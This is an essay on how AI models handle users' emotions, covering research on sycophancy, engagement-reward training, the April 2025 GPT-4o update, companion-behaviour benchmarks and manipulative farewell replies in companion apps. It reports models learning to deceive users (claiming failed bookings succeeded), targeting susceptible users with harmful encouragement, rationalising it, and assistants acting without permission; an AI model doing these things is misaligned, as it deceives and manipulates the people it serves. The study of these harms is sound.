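Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object merits it, as when someone fears a danger or is angry at an injustice. If the managers passed over the employee unfairly, anger is fitting and might lead to a complaint or a better job. Soothing the employee would improve the mood score but could remove the motive to act. A good reply to the cheerful user who had taken a dangerous dose of Tylenol would make that person more worried, which would count as a failure if the goal were to improve mood.

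Soothing makes more sense when a feeling is out of proportion, or so intense that the person can't think. Someone who panics the night before an exam may need to calm down before any advice is useful. Some users just want comfort, and an assistant that treats feelings as evidence would provide it, but it would be a mistake to assume that every unhappy user wants this.

Strong feelings can also distort advice. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models by having simulated users ask them about risky decisions. One user was an office worker who wanted to quit and write full-time, with about 500 followers, $75 a month from writing and six months of savings. The researchers presented the same facts over several messages, with or without expressions of distress, and another model scored how strongly each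 reply encouraged the plan.

Distress raised the average score from 18.6 to 31.5 out of 100. The increase was statistically significant for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Claude Opus 4.8's score fell, from 10.1 to 6.9, and that change was not significant.

Even when users expressed distress, the average reply was more cautious than encouraging. Some of the increase in encouragement may have been reasonable, because the emotional messages contained new information. A user who says "I can only breathe when I write" reveals a good deal about what they want. But exhaustion and desperation are reasons to suspect that someone may regret a sudden decision, and most of the models gave more encouragement when they should probably have been more careful.

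One proposed remedy is to discourage models from echoing users' feelings. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) argues that the usual training on human feedback confuses reducing distress with being useful. It suggests subtracting a small penalty from the reward if the emotional tone of the reply is too close to that of the user's message:

penalty = 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

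A similarity of 0.8 would bring a penalty of 0.05, and anything up to 0.3 would bring none. This could discourage a model from matching the employee's fury, but it would not address soothing. A calm, flattering reply to an angry message might avoid the penalty because its tone is very different, and a sad, fitting reply to news of a death might be penalized.

### Stress scores and tools for reflection

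Assistants that manage calendars and email can turn users' feelings into goals without discussing those feelings with them. In *Teaching AI to feel*, Hackett (2025) describes a working prototype inside an assistant called HeyJamie. It estimates stress, energy and other states from signals such as crowded calendars, slow replies and shorter sentences. Rushed emails and meetings that keep running over, for example, might produce a stress score of 0.74. It uses these estimates to set three controls: compassion, which softens its tone; protectiveness, which shields the user from demands; and initiative, which makes it more likely to act without being asked.

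In Hackett's example, the assistant would normally mention a meeting and ask whether to send the usual agenda. If the user seems stressed, it says it will handle the agenda and tells them to take five minutes to breathe. Hackett calls this the "same information", but the assistant has also stopped asking permission. Users would probably welcome this for an agenda, but the same setting could do harm if the assistant cancelled a meeting that the user was nervous about but needed to attend. Hackett admits some of the signals are unreliable and reports no test of whether the system helps people.

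Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note about tools that nobody has fully built yet, puts more emphasis on what users would choose for themselves. It proposes a coach that agrees on objectives with the user, asks questions and helps them separate what they want from what they think they should want. It also proposes a "guardian angel" that watches for signs of tiredness, hurry or agitation and can step in when someone may be about to make a mistake. Depending on the stakes, it might do nothing, show a subtle cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning.

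Forethought suggests starting with a tool that checks for heated emails and could propose a calmer version or a second look after a delay. For the employee, this would be much like drafting the resignation letter and suggesting they wait a night before sending it. The tool is meant to serve what the user will endorse later, which guards fairly well against both merely soothing users and acting on their anger. The employee may still be glad to have resigned after calming down, or may feel wonderful after sending the letter and regret it by Friday.

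However, later endorsement is difficult to measure. Forethought acknowledges that people may struggle to judge afterwards which content was useful to them, and suggests delayed ratings and occasional interviews, among other methods. A large decision is even harder to judge, because the employee will never find out how the other choice would have gone. An assistant can also influence the later judgement. If it keeps telling the employee that staying was wise, their agreement next month is weak evidence that it was.

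### Who sets the goal?

The employee asked for a letter, not for a better mood, a longer conversation or protection from regret. Treating feelings as evidence doesn't prevent an assistant from adding such goals, because somebody still has to choose the values in V. The example assumes a penalty of only 0.2 for giving a determined employee an unwanted suggestion to wait, but someone who has spent years being second-guessed at work might rate it much worse.

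A person can agree to emotion tracking without agreeing to a goal. Hackett's system requires people to opt in, shows them which states it estimates, and lets them adjust its sensitivity, exclude sources of data or turn it off. These are good protections, but a person could use them all without realising that a high stress score makes the assistant more likely to act on its own. Developers should explain what a score changes as well as how they calculate it. Forethought's agreed objectives are better in this respect because the user and the coach discuss the purpose before the coach starts work.

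Asking permission before every reply would exhaust users, and a person in distress may not want to choose settings. A sensible default is to do what the user asked and add at most a brief suggestion they can ignore. Stronger interventions need clearer permission, given when the user is calm. For instance, an employee could tell the assistant in advance to make them wait a night before sending anything angry.

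Users should also be able to correct the assistant, and their corrections should usually outweigh its guess about their feelings. In the resignation example, writing the letter becomes the best choice once the probability that the employee truly wants to resign passes about 0.89. Raising that probability from 0.4 would require evidence 12 times as likely to come from someone who wants to leave as from someone who would regret it. An angry tone is much weaker evidence than that, because both kinds of people are often angry. A statement like "I've planned this for a year and I start my new job on Monday" could be strong enough. But corrections help only if the model acts on them, and a plain request for honesty made hardly any difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

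A long record of a user's emotions can make these judgements more accurate. If the employee has talked calmly about leaving every month since spring, tonight's request is probably not an impulse. But the same record could reveal when the employee is easiest to influence, and their employer would obviously be interested in it. Errors can also persist, as with ChatGPT's safety summaries, so an assistant that has wrongly recorded someone as impulsive may keep questioning their decisions.

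Users' privacy depends partly on where a system stores their data and how it uses that data. Forethought would encrypt its psychological map of the user and keep it on the user's device. Hackett's prototype processes messages and calendars locally but collects anonymised summaries, including stress scores, to improve the system. By 2018, XiaoIce's developers had gathered more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies, and 70% of its responses came from its own past conversations. The developers discarded pairs that contained personally identifiable information, but XiaoIce could still reuse what people had confided in it when talking to strangers.

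The assistant often doesn't need a history of the user's feelings. A saved instruction like "make me wait before I send anything angry" contains far less sensitive information than a year of stress scores, and the user can read, change or delete it in a few seconds.

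## How training rewards shape emotional behaviour

An assistant's goals come from the rewards used in training as well as from its written instructions. A company can instruct its assistant to respect users' judgement and still reward it for thumbs-up ratings, clicks or long sessions. The model may then learn to manipulate users' feelings because doing so raises its reward, even if nobody intended it.

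### From a rating to a habit

Suppose a company trains its assistant on users' ratings. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model answers similar messages in different ways, because it draws each token partly at random. When people write about losing a promotion, 5% of its replies include a line such as "They never deserved you."
2. Users rate the replies. In this invented example, 70% of the replies with that line get a thumbs-up, compared with 50% of the others.
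3. Training makes the better-rated kind of reply more likely.
4. The updated model goes back to users. The line is now more common, and chance produces stronger versions, such as "I'm the only one who sees your worth." If users like those even more, training reinforces them next.

The size of the change depends on how hard the company trains. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, the ideal result of training, for two competing replies, is:

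new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and the difference in reward is 0.2 (70% minus 50%). If β is 0.1, the odds of the flattering line rise by a factor of about 7.4, and its share of replies goes from 5% to 28%. If β is 0.05, its share goes to 74% with the same user preferences, so a mild preference for flattery can lead to flattery in most replies.

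Ratings also arrive within seconds. If the employee resigns tonight and regrets it on Friday, the thumbs-up stays in the data.

Rewarding session length encourages different behaviour from rewarding user ratings. A reply that settles the problem may earn a thumbs-up and end the conversation, while one that raises a new worry may annoy the user but keep them typing.

### Chai's tests on real users

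*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research tested engagement rewards on users of its app, where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The company had fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data made it bland.

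The chatbot wrote four candidate replies, a much smaller model scored them, and the user saw the one with the highest score. The researchers didn't retrain the chatbot itself on the reward. The scoring model had learned from Chai's logs what users tended to do after different replies. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply or press a button to get a new one, and a third whether the user would both accept it and keep talking. Each version had its own group of new users for 30 days, and a comparison group had no scoring model.

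| What the scoring model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative to the comparison group. If 10% of that group came back on day 30, a 30.3% increase would mean about 13% did.

The version that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing users back. This gives some support to the XiaoIce developers' argument that a long-term measure discourages the crudest ways of prolonging a chat. Star ratings were less useful to Chai. Users gave the maximum four stars to 84% of the messages they rated, and a scoring model with a target of four stars had no clear effect on conversation length, while one with a target of at least three stars increased it by about 10%.

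Irvine and colleagues measured engagement, not loneliness or dependence, so their results don't show that the winning replies were manipulative. GPT-J was a weak model by later standards, and much of the benefit may have come from discarding replies that made no sense. Picking from four candidates is a mild form of optimisation, since it only selects among replies the chatbot already produces. But the company planned to go further, with a "data fly-wheel" in which it would use new conversations to retrain the chatbot and the scoring model in turn.

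### Targeting susceptible users

Training on users' reactions has a further danger if some users are much easier to sway than others. Suppose people ask an assistant whether to act on a harmful impulse. It can encourage them or urge caution, and the two replies earn these invented thumbs-up rates:

| Reply | Susceptible users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 90% | 10% |
| Caution | 20% | 70% |

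If 2% of users are susceptible, urging caution with everyone gets a thumbs-up 69.0% of the time, while encouraging everyone gets one 11.6% of the time. The highest-scoring policy, at 70.4%, is to encourage the susceptible users and caution the rest. The company would barely notice a gain of 1.4 points over cautioning everyone, and 98% of users would see no change. Training still favours this policy because a model can learn to respond differently to each kind of message. Training includes few examples of susceptible users because they are rare, but encouragement still gets more thumbs-up from them than caution does.

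To follow this policy, the model has to distinguish susceptible users from everyone else. With these numbers, encouragement raises the expected reward once the chance that a user is susceptible passes about 46%. Getting there from 2% takes evidence about 42 times as likely to come from a susceptible user as from anyone else. One sad word wouldn't be enough, but months of messages saying "you're the only one I can talk to" might be. A model that reads feelings well, or remembers past conversations, can therefore target more people. A learned link between certain cues and certain replies is enough for this, even without an explicit label for vulnerability.

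*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They retrained the model on these ratings and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

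At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who felt drawn to drugs, theft or violence. As a booking assistant, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. It also learned to leave out the risks when users were unsure about doing something harmful, and to agree with extreme political views.

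The researchers then made only some users susceptible in the therapy-like conversations. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and behave properly with everyone else. The same thing happened in a follow-up test without notes describing users as gullible. This makes the result more relevant to real products, where nobody labels users for the model.

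The attempted fixes worked poorly:

- Mixing in safety data. Even when up to 75% of the training data came from standard safety datasets, the harmful behaviour fell only a little in the therapy-like conversations. The model did score better on standard tests, which could reassure a developer who had no reason to be reassured.
- Filtering. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations that it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
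- Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. These often missed the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

Asking the model for its reasons didn't help much either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. They call this "motivated reasoning", but they don't treat the written reasons as proof of what caused the reply.

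This study can't show how many real people are susceptible, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they admit that the simulated users in one of them were unrealistic. However, harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to one small model. The study also suggests that paid raters are a safer source of feedback than users. The model usually has no information about the weaknesses of a rater who only scores conversations, though it can still learn to flatter raters in general.

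### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI soon had a similar problem in a real product. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's training combines several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change looked good on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

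A simple weighted average shows how that could happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.58. If the main signal has only 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.68. This can happen even when both signals are useful. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights, or a test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

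OpenAI's checks before launch were misleading. Automated tests had good results, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but didn't test for it before launches. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. OpenAI had made many versions of the update, and the one it called HH won the A/B test. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH prolonged conversations and praised people too readily. After the release, OpenAI's staff concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that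 users liked.

The A/B test could hardly have caught this mistake, because it measured almost the same thing as the new reward. If users enjoy flattery, they will reward it during training and then prefer it during testing. Choosing the version with the most returning users also selects whole models for engagement, much as Chai's scoring model selected single replies.

OpenAI changed the model's written instructions on the Sunday night and began to withdraw the update on the Monday. It described the restored version as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, a late-March update called GG, was one of those that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding, so the rollback removed the worst version but left some of the sycophancy in place.

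The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This fits evidence from companion chatbots that people's early liking overstates how appealing they will find the chatbots later. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

Commercial pressure continued after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. The new model was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A business target can influence which version a company releases, even though it isn't a training reward.

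### Does training for warmth cause errors?

Companies may also train a model to sound warm because users like it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect of such training on five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained the models to imitate the warmer replies and asked them questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

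Most conditions added something to the question, such as a sentence saying that the user felt sad or a mistaken guess at the answer.

| What the message included | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Any of three emotions | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

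The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, so an extra 7 points is a substantial increase. The paper's abstract reports larger increases, of 10 to 30 points, but the averages in its main analysis are mostly at or below 10. The pattern across conditions is as worrying as the size of the effect, because a developer who tested only plain questions would underestimate how often sad users get wrong answers.

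Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five models on replies rewritten to be cold. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues think models may have learned from human writing that kindness often goes with softening the truth. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, caused similar errors, but they were smaller and less consistent.

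Shi and colleagues challenged this explanation later in 2026 with the experiment that compared warmer replies with the original ones. Three of their question sets, on trivia, falsehoods and medicine, also appeared in the earlier study. Averaged over these sets and three models, accuracy fell by about 6 points whether the models were trained on the warm replies or the originals, so in this experiment warmth did not add to the average loss on these questions.

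The two results may be compatible. Shi and colleagues trained only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran their cold comparison only on larger models. Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training clearly reduced general knowledge in only one model, their smallest. Retraining itself may cause most of the damage in small models, with warmth accounting for more of it in large ones. Training a large model on the same conversations in a neutral tone would be a good test, because cold replies also differ from ordinary ones.

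The later study is weaker evidence about sycophancy. Its three models already gave the sycophantic answer on its test more than 93% of the time before any training, so they had little room to become more sycophantic. The finding that warm models accept more false beliefs is therefore better supported than the finding about plain questions.

When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, all six model versions they tested scored 5 to 24 points higher on a test of honesty under pressure. However, one untrained model's score on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%. It sometimes responded to an emotional medical question with crisis resources instead of an answer.

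Both studies mainly trained models to imitate replies rather than to earn rewards. Shi and colleagues ran one small experiment that rewarded a single model for empathy. Its empathy improved, but its factual recall and honesty got worse, and it became slightly more sycophantic. One run is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with earlier experiments, where simulated approval also did damage.

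Selective warmth also helped when it came from instructions instead of training. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm all the time, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts, it scored higher on trivia than with any other instruction they tried. An assistant could do the same with the employee, sympathising about the promotion while being plain about the notice period in their contract.

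### Training against emotional reliance

Companies can also train models to discourage dependence, as OpenAI did for the October 2025 update to GPT-5. It wrote a guide describing good and bad replies where there is a risk of emotional reliance, its term for much the same thing as emotional dependence. OpenAI used guides of this kind to teach the model and to measure its progress.

The 0.15% of weekly users who seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT would be about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages showed signs of such attachment. In one example of the new behaviour, a user prefers talking to AI over people, and the model thanks the user and explains that its role is to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them".

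OpenAI reported three improvements. Undesired replies in real conversations about reliance fell by about 80% compared with the August version of GPT-5. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, an automated grader found that 97% of replies met the company's standard, up from 50%. Clinicians who judged replies to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesired ones than GPT-4o had produced.

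The clinicians' figure is the most informative, although it uses an older model for comparison. The automated grader's score rose from 50% to 97%, which means failures fell by 94%, more than twice the drop the clinicians found. The different starting points may explain part of the gap. But the grader also applied the same guide that OpenAI had used in training, which makes a high score easier to reach.

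OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. Outside tests make it easier to compare recent models from different companies.

### Scoring companion-like behaviour

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EUDAIMONIA*, built one of the broadest such tests. It covers nine rules from a code of conduct that they developed with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety specialists. A model breaks a rule if it claims a personal life, expresses feelings of its own, flatters people without being asked, presents itself as a replacement for human company or tries to prolong a conversation beyond what the user wanted. These rules cover much of relationship-seeking behaviour. Adults can waive a rule, for instance by asking for role-play.

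The test works in four steps:

1. The researchers searched WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for opening messages that had led to a breach. They kept 322 and had models write 647 more from similar real messages.
2. Three older models answered each message. If any of them broke a rule, that rule became a check for the message. This produced 3,147 checks.
3. Each model under test writes one reply to each message.
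4. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, decides whether the reply breaks each rule on the list for that message. The violation rate is the share of checks that the model fails.

Using a judge from OpenAI or Google instead barely changed the ranking of models.

The newest of the 26 models tested came out in September 2026. xAI's Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, the lowest rate; 19 months earlier, Grok-3 had failed 67.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, while DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open models stayed at around 60%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both rank above Grok-4.7 on a general index of ability, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at keeping an emotional distance from users. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason didn't meaningfully change its failure rate.

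Across all the models, two of the most common failures were not making clear that the user was talking to an AI and offering the AI in place of human company. Each occurred in 63% of the relevant checks. Even Grok-4.7 failed 53% of the checks on disclosing that it was an AI.

Huang and colleagues deliberately chose messages that had caused trouble before, so these rates don't mean that Grok-4.7 behaves badly in 14% of ordinary conversations. They point out that a breach is a behaviour linked to risk, not a demonstrated harm. In OpenAI's example of a good reply about reliance, the model says it is "really glad" that the user enjoys talking with it. That would probably break the rule against expressing feelings, although the rest of the reply encourages the user to spend time with other people.

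INTIMA (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) gives credit for such encouragement. Its 368 prompts cover 31 kinds of companion-like behaviour, and graders label each response as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neither. In tests of Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, reinforcing companionship was much more common than maintaining boundaries. Those models are old, but the scheme is still useful because it separates a model that handles an attached user well from one that just sounds distant.

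Scoring a single reply misses behaviour that develops later, so Huang and colleagues also used 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was fine but a later one broke a rule. Grok-4.7 failed at least one check in 39% of these conversations, compared with 32% of the opening messages. Some increase is expected because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 also fell from fifth and sixth place to 11th and 14th, mainly because they used more flattery and artificially human speech in the longer conversations. The researchers keep these conversations private so companies can't train on them.

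Even this longer test uses a fixed script. The model replies to a real user's messages, but the user wrote them in response to ChatGPT, not the model under test. The test therefore can't show how a model and a user gradually influence each other. It also covers only five turns, far fewer than a user would have in months of daily use.

The list of checks also misses some rule-breaking. A newer model loses no points for breaking a rule in response to a message if none of the three older models broke that rule in response to the same message, so a new form of manipulation could go unrecorded. An average over many users' messages might not reveal the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues produced. To catch that, a tester would need to send the same message from users with different histories and compare the replies.

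## Manipulative messages in companion apps

Goodbyes are a good place to look for emotional manipulation because the user has just said they want to leave. If the companion's reply plays on guilt or curiosity to keep them there, it works against that choice. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) is the main study of these replies. It examined how often people say goodbye to chatbots, audited how six companion apps respond, and ran experiments on how people react to manipulative replies.

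### Why a goodbye is easy to detect

A fair number of people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, as they would to a person. De Freitas and colleagues searched three collections of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a companion app for wellbeing. The third collection came from an earlier experiment with a companion based on GPT-4, where 11.8% of 2,198 conversations included a farewell.

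Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and the rate passed 50% in some of the longest. The researchers searched every message, so longer conversations had more chances to produce a match, which probably explains part of the increase.

An app can recognise many goodbyes from a list of phrases, and a language model can recognise most of the rest from context, so neither needs an emotion detector. In Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), Julian De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, calls a farewell a "voluntary signal". He argues that a company will be tempted to use that signal if it earns more when people stay longer. Most of the apps in the audit make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising.

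### Six ways to hold on to a user

For the audit, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers tested six apps and collected 200 replies to farewells from each. Two of the researchers read the replies, marked the manipulative ones and sorted these into six tactics.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
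|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Claims that leaving will hurt the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that push the user to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
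| Coercive restraint | Implies that the user can't go without permission | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | "So what's your favourite film?" (invented) | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.AI at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%. Flourish had none. Across the other five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative. Including Flourish would lower the figure to 31%.

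A figure of 43% has also circulated, from one version of the study's abstract. The full working paper gives 37% in its abstract and 37.4% in its results, and the counts for the individual apps support 37.4%, although the closing discussion still has "nearly half". The most recent summary, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, which announced a talk by De Freitas in August 2026, puts the figure at "over one-third". The researchers don't explain the higher number, but it matches the average for PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika and Character.AI without Chai (347 of 800, or 43.4%), so it may come from an earlier calculation.

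That figure depends on what the researchers counted as manipulative. A friend might say "You're leaving already?", and few people would feel manipulated by it. But even without the premature-exit replies, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies still count as manipulative. At most 129 used the two harshest tactics, claiming emotional harm or holding the user back. A sceptical reader might put the rate of serious manipulation nearer to one goodbye in eight than one in three, which is still a lot for users who had exchanged only a few messages with the companion.

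The rate per conversation is lower still, since most people leave without saying goodbye. If 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations include a farewell and 37.4% of farewells get a manipulative reply, about 4% to 9% of conversations would contain one. The estimate is rough because the farewell rates come from different chatbots.

### Do the messages keep people talking?

De Freitas and colleagues tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults, leaving out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Participants then saw a notice that their required time was over and chose one of three farewells to send. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of the manipulative lines, chosen at random. Participants could then press a prominent "End Conversation" button or stay for up to ten more minutes. Those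 who stayed earned a small bonus, which they hadn't been told about beforehand.

The table shows what they did next. Its last column comes from a separate experiment on whether people would consider quitting the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intent to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
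| Coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic worked, and the most effective, fear of missing out, was also one of the mildest. Jessie told users it wanted to say "one more thing" before they left, which added about three messages and 80 seconds. The researchers report that manipulative farewells raised engagement by up to 14 times, a figure that is so high because people who got a neutral goodbye hardly wrote anything.

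The neutral reply also included a wish for a peaceful day, which closes a conversation, while most of the other replies invited an answer. A friendly question such as "What are you up to tonight?" might also have kept people for a message or two, but the experiment didn't test one. Still, "No, you're not going" isn't a question, and it kept people longer than either reply that included one.

After the chat, participants rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity helped explain all the effects of the "one more thing" hook. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words under every tactic, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that they sent a short complaint and left. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects. These explanations are less certain than the effects because the researchers could randomly assign the replies but not the feelings.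 Someone who stayed for another minute may decide afterwards that they must have been curious.

Politeness probably mattered too, though it wasn't among the feelings participants rated. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. About 43% of these people gave a polite reply, and 75% said again that they wanted to leave. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to come back later, "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less polite, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

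Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, compares this behaviour with the Tamagotchi, a 1996 electronic pet that "died" if its owner neglected it. Children and adults knew it was a toy and looked after it anyway. The sociologist Sherry Turkle argued at the time that people respond to machines that prompt them for care, whether or not they think the machines understand anything.

Another weakness of the experiment as a model of real life is that participants said goodbye because a notice told them to, so they may not have wanted to leave when they received the manipulative message. However, they had finished the paid task and, as far as they knew, would gain nothing by staying.

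### Conversation length and the risk of losing customers

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people are easier to keep in a chat once they have got to know a companion. They had 1,160 people chat for either five or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and the "one more thing" hook worked equally well after both. As before, curiosity explained some of the effect but enjoyment didn't.

The curiosity hook evidently works without a long acquaintance. But the difference between five and 15 minutes is weak evidence about someone who has confided in the same companion every night for a year. The researchers suspect that appeals to guilt could become stronger in a long relationship, but they tested only the curiosity hook here.

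Manipulation can also lose a company customers. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app in which a user said goodbye and the companion gave one of the same replies. Coercive restraint and emotional neglect made people much more inclined to quit the app, criticise it to others and hold the company legally responsible. Pressure to respond made them more inclined to quit and to criticise the app. Premature exit made them slightly more inclined to hold the company legally responsible, but no more inclined to quit or criticise the app.

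The "one more thing" hook had no significant effect on any of these measures. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but apparently not by enough to put them off. This gives companies a bad incentive, because the reply that keeps users longest is also the one users are least likely to punish them for. De Freitas told Karpas that tactics people don't notice are "particularly pernicious", and that regulators may want to decide which of them are acceptable.

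According to the HBS AI Institute, the hook drew less curiosity-driven engagement when people thought it was meant to manipulate them. It therefore fails the test of whether an influence would still work on someone who knew how it worked, or at least it works less well on them. A companion that had something useful to add could say what it was and let the user decide.

### Brief chats and invented users

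GPT-4o wrote most of the user's messages in the audit and the researchers supplied the goodbyes, so only the apps' replies were real in what the working paper's abstract calls "1,200 real farewells". A human user might be ruder, more affectionate or more obviously tired, and a companion might respond differently to each.

The audit also covered only new accounts or new conversations, with four exchanges before the goodbye. It is hard to know which way this affects the result. *CompanionSafe* (2026) suggests that brief tests may understate problems. It tested ten language models as companions, and their average failure rate rose from 9.80% after one turn to 28.14% after seven. But these were models, not finished apps, and the failures included other harms besides manipulation, such as control and infidelity.

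In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) audited Replika with nine simulated users, including some with depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Companion apps often treat new accounts differently, so to make the test more realistic, they had each simulated user first spend 40 exchanges getting to know Replika. An emotion classifier labelled 39.8% of Replika's replies as mainly curious and 20.7% as caring, while disapproval was nearly absent. Juneja and Lomidze think the curiosity serves to keep people talking. That may be true, but good listeners also ask questions, so a high rate of curiosity alone is not evidence of manipulation. The shortage of disapproval is more worrying, because they also judged 15.2% of the replies harmful, often for going along with self-harm or disordered eating.

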